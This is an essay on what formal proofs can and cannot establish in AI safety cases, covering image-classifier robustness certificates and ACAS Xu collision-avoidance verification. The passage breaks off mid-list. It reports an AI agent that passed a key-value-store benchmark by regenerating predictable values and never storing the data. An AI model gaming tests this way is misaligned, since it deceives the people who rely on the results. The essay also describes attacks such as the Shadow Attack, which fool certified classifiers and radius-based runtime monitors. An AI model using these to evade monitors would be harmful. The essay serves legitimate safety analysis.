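# What domain-limited formal guarantees can and cannot support in AI safety cases

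## What a proof covers and what a safety case must show

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input or situation in a stated set. Computer scientists have produced such proofs for circuits and small programs for decades, and more recently for neural networks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

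A proof is the strongest evidence a safety case can include for the situations the proof covers. However, those situations are specified in advance, and the safety case must also address any others the system encounters in use.

### The form of a guarantee

Most guarantees about neural networks have the same shape. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as an implication: if the input x belongs to one set, the output f(x) belongs to another. With the conditions spelled out, it becomes:

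for every x in D, f(x) satisfies S, given P.

D is the verified domain, the set of inputs or situations over which the proof holds. S is the specification, the property the proof establishes, which may not capture the harm people care about. P stands for the premises, which the proof takes as given, such as a bound on sensor error, a physical model, or the behaviour of the hardware. *What the Proofs Assume*, a page from the developers of the formally verified operating-system kernel seL4, states that the proofs rest on correct assembly code and on hardware that works as advertised. The proofs also begin only after the kernel has loaded correctly, so they don't cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code.

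A toy example from *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates these parts. Let f(x) = x, let D be the numbers within 0.1 of 1, and let S require an output of at least 1. The claim that f satisfies S for every x in D is false, because f(0.99) = 0.99. If S instead requires an output of at least 0.9, the claim is true for all of the infinitely many numbers in D, and one line of algebra proves it. At x = 0.5 the function returns 0.5, which violates S, but the proof is still valid because 0.5 is not in D.

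The same example shows why proofs are useful. A tester who tried 1, 1.05 and 1.1 against the original requirement would have seen three passes and missed the problem. More tests help only up to a point. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, put the practical limit of testing at failure probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ (Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*), assuming test cases are drawn with exactly the frequencies of real operation. For the far lower rates required in aviation, he cites a calculation that testing could take 114,000 years.

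Running the real software on the real machine tests the premises that a proof assumes, so Rushby wants even formally verified software to be thoroughly tested.

Proofs about large networks come from a program called a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. Liu and colleagues call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't there. To run faster, many verifiers compute a set of possible outputs that is too large, which makes them incomplete. Suppose a network computes x − x for x between 0.9 and 1.1. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each term subtracts one range from the other and gets anything from −0.2 to 0.2. It will fail to prove that the output stays below 0.1, even though this is true. Incompleteness of this kind leaves some true properties unproved, but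 unsoundness is much worse because it can put a false statement into a safety case as if it were mathematically proved.

Even a flawless verifier works on a description of the system. In *BP*, an essay on the fine print of security proofs, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) separate deductive statements, which follow from axioms, from inductive ones, which rest on observation. A theorem is deductive, but the claim that a deployed system is secure is inductive, so no theorem can establish it alone. They still see a large practical benefit in proofs, because reviewers can stop worrying about the part the proof covers and spend their time on the premises.

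### What the safety case claims

One widely used definition, which *Safe AI* (2022) quotes, requires the argument to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The term "assurance case" extends the idea to properties other than safety, though many writers use the two interchangeably. A case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom, an argument that connects them, and a context that fixes which system, which use and which surroundings the claim is about. (Notations and standards for laying this out differ between industries.)

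A safety case's top claim is about a system in use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain why in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*: the hazards are all in the environment, so it makes no sense to discuss the safety of a mechanism without one. They note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. A theorem about a neural network, however strong, covers only a component, so a car can still hit a wall even if its steering network is proven never to turn the wheel more than ten degrees.

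The move from evidence about components to a claim about the system is easiest to see in a single step of argument. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a test campaign, which is sound if the method of judging the results is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software tested is the software that will run. For the conclusion to follow strictly, the case also needs a side claim that nothing else could have spoiled the tests, and that claim needs its own evidence.

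Put a proof in the place of the test campaign and the same discipline applies. To get from "S holds on D, given P" to "this system will not cause this harm in use", the case needs to establish that:

- the system in use stays inside D;
- the premises P are true there;
- S really does rule out the harm;
- the program that runs is the program in the proof.

The proof is not evidence for any of these. A specific reason to doubt one of them is called a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a finished case must either refute every defeater or openly accept it as residual risk.

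One way to shorten the list is to narrow the claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a top-level claim for the US Department of Defense that covers a system only "while operating within its defined scope". Car makers similarly define an operational design domain, meaning the road types, weather and speeds for which they design a vehicle and in which it may operate. Restricting the scope is legitimate and often wise. But the verified domain is usually a set of numbers, such as pixel values or relative speeds, while an operational design domain is described in terms such as "motorways, daylight, no snow". The safety case must therefore show that the operational design domain fits within the verified domain, and that the vehicle detects when it leaves the operational design domain.

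### Where the uncovered remainder comes from

A proof does not cover anything the system may meet in use that lies outside the verified domain or breaks one of the proof's premises. The specification can also miss a harm inside that domain. A safety case must address both kinds of gap, which have four sources.

Some inputs simply fall outside D. A proof about small changes to a particular photograph holds for no other photograph.

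A system's actual surroundings may differ from the model of them used in a proof. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions proofs that a storage system survives a crash. These proofs can assume a guarantee about writing data to disk that the actual device does not provide.

The specification may not cover the harm. In another case that Krentsel and colleagues discuss, an AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. It delivered a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand. It never stored the values it was given, and nobody had written down that requirement. A machine-checked proof against the same requirements and the same predictable data would also have succeeded. Letting a language model write the specification does not obviously help. *Toward Safe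 LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from plain language into formal notation tend to be correct in syntax but are often wrong in meaning, so a proof built on them risks false assurance.

Finally, the deployed program may differ from the one in the proof. The verifier typically analyses an idealised network, while the deployed one runs with particular arithmetic on a particular machine. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) illustrates three deployments of one theoretical network. In one of them, a hidden behaviour appears and flips the classes.

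*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) divides the assurance of any system into four claims: the requirements match what the customer intends, the assumptions describe the world correctly, the specification satisfies the requirements, and the implementation satisfies the specification. Formal proof can establish only the last two, because they relate one document to another, while the first two relate a document to the customer's intentions or to the world.

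Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can certify that a richer model or a more careful specification has closed those two gaps as well. Any formal description of the world is itself a model, and adding detail extends what it covers without showing that nothing important is left out. They allow exceptions for bounded problems. If an 8-bit adder only has to give the right sum for each pair of inputs, under fixed rules of logic, then the specification and the model can both be exact. The gap reopens if the adder's temperature tolerance also matters. This seems right, and it suggests that the useful question about any AI system is how closely it resembles the adder. A car in traffic, for example, does not resemble it much.

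Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the implementation, even though the aviation industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. They trace the software-related failures to requirements that did not deal with the hazards. Their worst example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS flight-control function could act on a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. This record does not show that proofs are unnecessary for neural networks. I think no code review can establish what a million learned weights will do, and Bloomfield and Rushby count verification among the difficult steps for AI.

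### How much the remainder matters

That depends on how often the system enters the remainder and what happens when it does. Take one hour of operation. Call the hour "inside" if every input lies in D and every premise holds throughout. Let q be the chance that the hour is not inside, and let h be an upper bound on the chance of harm in an hour that isn't. Then, by the ordinary rule for total probability:

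P(harm) ≤ P(inside) · P(harm | inside) + q · h

A proof affects only the first term. That term is zero if S rules out the harm completely, because P(harm | inside) is then zero, but it stays positive if S misses part of the harm, however good the proof is. Inputs outside the domain, an incorrect model of the environment and changes to the program all contribute to q.

Suppose the proof and the specification are both perfect. Let q be 10⁻³ per hour, or roughly one excursion in six weeks of continuous running, and let one excursion in a hundred end in harm, so h = 0.01. The bound is then 10⁻⁵ per hour, all of it from excursions, which the proof does not cover.

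Whether 10⁻⁵ is acceptable depends on the stakes. For catastrophic airliner failures, the usual limit is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby explains this figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which gives about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten subsystems with ten potentially catastrophic failures apiece, and none should occur during the fleet's lifetime, each failure can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The rate for the example system is ten thousand times higher. With h still at 0.01, meeting the limit requires q below 10⁻⁷, or less than about one excursion in the fleet's lifetime. Alternatively, q could stay the same if a monitor and a fallback reduced h to 10⁻⁶, making excursions nearly harmless.

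Improving the proof changes neither number, because the proof contains no information about q. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the operational profile as a function that gives the probability of each input in actual use. The chance that an input falls in D is the sum of those probabilities over D. A proof treats all members of D alike, whether they occur every day or never, so the profile has to come from another source, such as recorded mileage. For example, a lane-keeping network with a proof for dry roads has a quite different q in Phoenix than in Bergen, even though the theorem is the same.

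Engineers of fault-tolerant computers faced this problem early. David Powell of LAAS-CNRS called the probability that a proof's assumptions hold in the real system "assumption coverage". *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) treats it as an upper limit on the system's dependability. Weaker assumptions hold more often, but they can require more machines. A system can tolerate one faulty computer with two machines if a faulty machine simply stops, but it needs four if a faulty machine may do anything, including send contradictory messages. Four machines offer more chances for something to break, so better coverage does not always make the system more dependable.

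Under one theorem, q can vary by eight orders of magnitude across real designs. Latronico, Miner and Koopman (2004), in *Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees*, studied a protocol by which the computers in a safety-critical network agree on which of them are working. Its proof held up to a maximum number of faults. Across 12,600 possible configurations, q, the chance of exceeding that maximum in a one-hour mission, ranged from below 10⁻¹¹ to above 10⁻³.

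One weakness of the inequality is that it treats every source of doubt as something that varies from hour to hour. Fog does, but a wrong sensor model is wrong in every hour the system runs. An assessor who is 99% sure of a premise like the sensor model must count an average q of 0.01 from that doubt alone, ten times the figure in the example.

For doubts of this lasting kind, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use a different formula, and it is kinder to proofs. Let p be the assessor's confidence that the software has no relevant faults at all, and let r be the chance that faulty software fails on any one occasion. The probability of surviving n occasions is then:

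p + (1 − p) · (1 − r)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If p is 0.9, the chance of never failing is at least 0.9 over a thousand flights or a hundred million. No feasible amount of testing could supply that kind of long-run assurance. A proof can raise p, but "no faults" has to include having the right requirements and true assumptions, and confidence in those comes from outside the proof. A p of 0.9 is also not enough by itself. Rushby notes that a regulator who approves ten aircraft types at that level should expect one of them to have a fault, and so also needs failure-free flying, first with a small fleet and then with a larger one.

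## Image classifiers certified within a small distance of an input

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "stop sign". More than a decade ago, researchers found that small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can flip a neural network's label while the picture looks the same to a person. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that no such change exists below a given size. For one image x, a classifier F and a radius ε, it has this form:

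for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

The verified domain is a ball of images centred on the input x. The specification is that the classifier gives every image in the ball the same label as x, whether or not that label is correct.

The bars stand for a distance, and researchers mostly use one of two. One is the largest change to any single pixel value, usually written as a fraction of the maximum brightness, 255. With a radius of 2/255, every pixel value can change by up to two brightness levels. The other is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

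### Bound propagation

Bound propagation works out, layer by layer, what range of values each neuron can take when the input varies within the ball. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and a network with two hidden neurons decides whether it shows a stop sign. Both neurons apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

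h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = h₂ − h₁ + 0.2

The network answers "stop sign" when y is positive. For the original picture, h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is 0.5, so y is 0.5.

If each pixel can move by up to 0.1, the difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4. Similarly, h₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest y consistent with those ranges is 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.1. This is positive, so the label holds for every picture in the ball.

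At a radius of 0.15, the method fails to prove the property. The difference x₁ − x₂ now ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, so after ReLU h₁ ranges from 0 to 0.5, while h₂ ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. This gives a lower bound of −0.1 on y, although the true minimum is 0.2 and no adversarial example exists. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.45, with the largest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.75. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0.6 and repeating the arithmetic on each half gives a lower bound of 0.05 in both cases, which proves the property for the whole ball.

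The leading verifiers do this on a much larger scale. They replace plain ranges with linear functions of the input, which lose less information, and on large networks they usually split the problem into cases by whether a neuron is on or off. Every split can double the number of cases, so some images take a very long time to verify. The training has to change too, and *Position* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) describes an extra training penalty that keeps the bounds tight.

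### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation has to follow every layer of the network, whereas randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most frequent label. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, which researchers call the smoothed classifier, and not to the network inside it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

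R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here pA is a lower bound on the probability that the network assigns the winning label to a noisy copy of the input, and pB is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution.

The proof considers the worst case. Suppose there are only two labels. Of all the classifiers that give the winning label with probability pA, the easiest to attack has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance d towards that boundary lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). The label stays the same if this probability is above one half, which holds when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). The argument needs no assumption about the network, so it works for networks of any size.

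With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is about 1.16. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a distance of 1.16 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.76 brightness levels. Brightening the whole image by one level moves it by 1.52, which is outside the ball. An attacker who concentrates the change in fewer pixels can alter each of them more. According to Cohen and colleagues, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

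Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from samples, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most likely class and 100,000 more to bound its probability, which left at most a 0.1% chance per image that the certified radius was too large. Over a test set of 10,000 images, that allows for up to ten false certificates on average.

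Certifying one full-size image took 110 seconds. Labelling it by a vote over 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this quicker vote will produce a label. An attacker who stays inside the certified ball can push the vote close to a tie, and the procedure then declines to answer, which may be as harmful as a wrong answer when a car needs to recognise a stop sign.

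### What certified accuracy counts

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate of radius at least r.

A certified accuracy of 66% at 2/255 means that an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most two levels can't push the error rate on the test images above 34%. No amount of testing with attacks could establish this limit. However, the proof covers only images within that distance of a test image, and a new camera image will almost never be that close to one. Extending the result to new images takes ordinary statistics. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is about one percentage point, provided the new images come from the same source as the test images, which the proof doesn't establish.

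The figure also depends heavily on the radius. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports results for ordinary Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,021 images that researchers collected later to match the CIFAR-10 test set. The method gave 39% of the images a correct label with a radius above 0.3. The share fell to 24% at 0.5 and 12% at 0.7.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

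CIFAR-10 consists of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. ImageNet has full-size photographs in a thousand classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version with 200 classes. The CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet figures below come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), and the ImageNet figures come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025).

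| Images | Allowed change | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 per value | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 1.0 | 79% | 64% |

The ImageNet rows use smoothing, so they hold with statistical confidence, while the others are deterministic proofs. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% and 37% at the same two ImageNet radii, and results have improved considerably since. The newer method uses a diffusion model, an image generator that can remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before a classifier labels it, and this approach still leads on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster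 and outperforms every listed method except those using diffusion models.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the best certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, do best on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 8/255. If the output can change by at most K per unit of input distance, a score m above the decision threshold can't cross it within a distance of m/K. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet.

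Certification reduces ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network trained for the larger radius classifies 57% of clean images correctly, compared with 84% for the one trained for the smaller radius. The certified figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of images for the network in the first row, even with 1,000 seconds per image, so that network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.6%.

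Verifiers for networks that were not designed for easy certification handle much smaller networks, though parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track with a proof or a counterexample, and the organisers marked one of its answers as incorrect. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came second.

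On VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, but some of those let only a single pixel vary. On CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters it settled 80% of the questions. Its own developers had proposed that benchmark and had left out the images that a simpler version of their method could already verify. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it managed 61.5%. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but that benchmark contains almost no false properties, so it might not expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof. (Rounding errors are one way for that to happen.)

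The least encouraging result was for traffic-sign classifiers. The competition included 45 robustness properties for them, allowing changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels. No tool proved any of these properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

### Fog, blur and rotation

Natural changes to a picture usually move it far outside the certified ball. In a 224×224 image, shifting a sharp, full-height edge between black and white sideways by one pixel changes the image by a Euclidean distance of about 26, more than twenty times the radius in the worked example. A small rotation similarly shifts every edge in the picture. Certified networks might still classify the changed images correctly, but only experiments can show whether they do.

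Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths. They measured the average certified radius, counting it as zero when the label was wrong. The classifiers did fairly well against fine-grained damage such as random noise and pixelation, but much worse against changes that vary slowly across the picture (fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast). For these changes, the average radius was up to 54% smaller on the most heavily damaged images than on clean ones. Networks trained for robustness without certificates kept a high accuracy on the same images, so the difficulty of the images alone does not explain the drop.

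A likely reason is that training on noisy images teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog alters. Results in an earlier paper, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), fit this explanation. Training with Gaussian noise, which Cohen and colleagues also used to prepare their networks for smoothing, raised accuracy under glass blur from 57% to 80% but lowered accuracy under fog from 90% to 72%.

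The results in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) look milder. Averaged over all kinds of damage, a standard smoothed classifier's accuracy falls from 69% at the mildest strength to 60% at the most severe. In the mildest fog, the methods the paper compares score between 67% and 74%. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because an average over all kinds of damage can hide a large loss on a few of them, and the fog figures are for light fog.

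Sun and colleagues added artificial variations to the training images, covering both slow and rapid changes across the picture, and improved on other training methods by an average of 18.3% on CIFAR-10 benchmarks and 26.3% on CIFAR-100 benchmarks. These gains are test results, not guarantees. A safety case for a camera that will be used in fog needs measurements in fog. A pixel-distance certificate can't replace them, because training for the certificate may make performance in fog worse.

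### Wrong labels with valid certificates

A certificate can also lead people to trust a wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed the Shadow Attack, which makes changes much larger than the certified radius but hard for a person to notice. It favours changes that are smooth, affect red, green and blue alike, and barely alter the overall colour balance, like a faint shadow. It also searches for a picture far inside the region the classifier assigns to a wrong class. Against smoothing, it adjusts the picture until hundreds of noisy copies get the same wrong label.

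On CIFAR-10, the attacked images, which were mislabelled, received larger certified radii on average than natural images at every noise level. At σ = 0.5, the mean radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones. The attack was less effective on ImageNet, where the radii were nearly equal at σ = 0.25 and smaller for attacked images at higher noise (0.38 against 0.61 at σ = 0.5). The attack also worked against classifiers certified by bound propagation. At a radius of 8/255, nine small networks on average correctly labelled and certified 28% of natural images, and incorrectly labelled and certified 33% of attacked images.

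All of these certificates are technically correct. The classifier does give the same label to every picture within the certified radius of the attacked picture, but that label is wrong. The radius is the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. Cullen and colleagues argue that researchers have encouraged a misreading by describing it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, when the picture at the centre may itself be adversarial. In their extreme example, a classifier favours the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input, so every picture gets a certificate even though most of the labels are wrong.

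Researchers know the right labels in a test set, so they can exclude wrong labels from certified accuracy. A deployed system has no right labels to compare against. The certified radius can't reliably fill this gap as a runtime monitor, a check that decides during operation whether to trust an output. The Shadow Attack defeats a monitor that accepts labels with a large radius and sends the rest to a fallback. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information a deployed system gets from certification is the absence of a certificate. A system could reasonably use the fallback when a certificate is missing, but it shouldn't rule out the fallback just because the radius is large.

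Publishing the radius may help an attacker, who can then skip searching within that distance of the image. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues present an attack that uses this information. The attack produced the smallest label-changing alteration 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the alterations by more than 10%. They therefore advise restricting certificates to people with trusted access to the model.

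### What the defenders reply

If a classifier labels a clean picture correctly and has a certificate of radius R for it, no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the label. Before certificates, no defence could offer that guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers proposed defences that seemed to work until someone devised a stronger attack. Critics and defenders agree that a certificate ends this cycle for one defined threat, because no attack within the radius can succeed, including those nobody has invented yet.

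In a safety case, this guarantee answers one defeater, the worry that a better search will find a change of under 2/255 that the testers missed. That is useful where an attacker can edit the digital image but has to keep the edits small. It helps much less for a camera on a public road, where someone can put a sticker on a sign. Even where the threat model fits, an error rate of up to 34% would have to be acceptable, or something else in the system would have to catch the errors.

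The other reply is to change the shape of the verified domain. Semantic certificates cover the images that a meaningful transformation can produce, such as every amount of blur up to a limit, instead of a ball of pixel changes. *GSmooth* (2022) extends randomized smoothing to transformations that include rotational and zoomed blur, with the radius measuring the strength of the transformation. In its experiments, accuracy under attack and on corrupted images was always higher than the certified accuracy, as it should be if the certificates are sound.

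The sets can still be very small. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers camera movements in indoor robotics of around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. The benchmark describes each movement by the range of values that each pixel takes. These ranges also include pictures that no camera position would produce, so some of the counterexamples may be pictures that the robot could never take.

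Researchers have also verified networks over modelled families of weather changes, but every semantic certificate covers only changes that someone has described. Sun and colleagues set such certificates aside because they wanted to know how well a classifier performs on images damaged in ways its developers had not anticipated.

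## Aircraft collision avoidance: verified networks that still allow collisions

A certificate for an image classifier covers one decision on one picture. A collision avoidance system makes a new decision every second, and each decision changes the situation a second later. A proof of safety therefore has to cover the motion of both aircraft throughout the encounter, which the best-known early proofs in this field did not do.

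ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, the planned successor to TCAS, which all large commercial aircraft have to carry. Once a second, ACAS Xu takes the relative position, heading and speed of another aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right, or a strong turn left or right. In the prototype that researchers have studied most, a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

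To compute the advisories in advance, the designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for each action, and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. An optimisation then scored every advisory in every state on a grid. The resulting table exceeds 2 GB, even after the developers thinned it by a factor of about 180. By comparison, a recent flight management computer cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) has 512 MB of memory.

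Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table. Together they take up less than 3 MB, and each has 300 ReLU neurons. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). The networks are a research prototype based on an early version of the table, so their flaws are not necessarily flaws in the ACAS Xu system that the aviation industry standardised in 2020.

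### Ten properties of a single output

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a verifier for networks of this kind and used it to check ten properties of the prototype. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLU neurons, the only nonlinear parts of these networks. It allows a neuron's input and output to temporarily violate the ReLU function, then tries to correct them. It splits the problem into cases where a neuron is on or off only when repeated corrections fail, because 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off.

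Property 3 is about an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the own aircraft. Written out, it requires that

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then "clear of conflict" does not have the best score.

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the intruder's direction relative to the own aircraft's nose, and ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's, with both angles in radians. Speeds are in feet per second. The property requires the network to advise a turn. The other properties have the same form. For example, Property 5 requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, and Property 10 requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away.

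Some properties apply to one network and others to nearly all of them, which makes 171 checks in total. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on five. All but one of the counterexamples were to Property 2, which forbids "clear of conflict" from being the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and so concluded that the requirement was wrong. In the remaining counterexample, the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

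Property 3 held for all 42 networks to which it applies. (Strictly speaking, none of these proofs is certain, because the program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but did not guarantee soundness.)

### Why the aircraft can still collide

A property like this is open-loop, meaning that it relates one input of the network to one output. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks", and a simple calculation with Property 3 shows why.

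The two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the own aircraft a little over 20 feet sideways. Researchers in this field count any approach within 500 feet horizontally and at about the same altitude as a collision (officially, a near mid-air collision). The proof about the network's advice is correct, but if the two aircraft are level with each other, they collide by this definition whatever the network advises.

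Advising a turn at every step does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision, even when there is plenty of time. A controller that alternates between strong left and strong right turns every second satisfies Property 3, but the aircraft flies almost straight ahead.

The claim that a safety case needs is closed-loop, which means that it covers the controller and the aircraft together over time. If N(s) is the advisory in state s, and g is the motion of both aircraft over the next second, then

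s₁ = g(s₀, N(s₀)), s₂ = g(s₁, N(s₁)), and so on,

and the claim is that no starting state s₀ ever leads to a collision state. This specification is much closer to the harm. The price is a new set of premises, because g is a model of how aircraft fly, how pilots respond and what intruders do.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved a claim of this form in 2019 for two simpler open-source systems of their own, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They divided the possible encounters into cells and used a verifier to find every advisory a network could give in each cell. From these advisories, they computed every cell the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. For HorizontalCAS, this took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. The proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet for all future time.

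The proof also depends heavily on its premises. It assumes that the own aircraft flies at exactly 200 feet per second, that the intruder flies at exactly 185, and that both follow fixed turn rates. Allowing even slight variation in the turn rates made the proof fail. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained more cautious networks, which tolerate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but raise more alerts. They could not prove safety when they made the two speeds equal or allowed position errors of 5%. For VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents, the proof held for variations in acceleration of up to 5 feet per second squared but not 6.

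The VerticalCAS proof also failed with a pilot delay of three seconds. If the intruder is just above, the system advises a descent. A pilot still following an earlier instruction to climb may pass above the intruder, and the system then reverses its advice. These reversals can repeat until the aircraft collide. A rule against repeated reversals restored the proof.

A failed proof does not show that a collision is possible, because the method is incomplete. It assumes that any advisory found in a cell could occur anywhere in that cell, so it includes encounters that could never happen.

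### The search backwards from collisions

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, noted that there was still no proof that the 45 networks prevent collisions from every initial state. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, report that earlier closed-loop work on these networks had covered only particular scenarios with small sets of starting states. They set out to verify the full range of own-aircraft speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200, and all directions of approach.

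The assumptions were deliberately favourable: sensors are perfect, the own aircraft obeys every advisory instantly and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A real system must handle much worse conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

Bak and Tran avoided analysing the inside of the networks. They rounded the state of the encounter to a grid before passing it to a network, so that every state in the same box gets the same advisory. Finding out what the controller does in a box then only takes one run of the network. The search goes like this:

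1. Cut the set of all possible collisions into small pieces. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each piece, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given a particular advisory.
3. Run the networks on the boxes in that earlier set, and keep only the boxes in which they really give that advisory.
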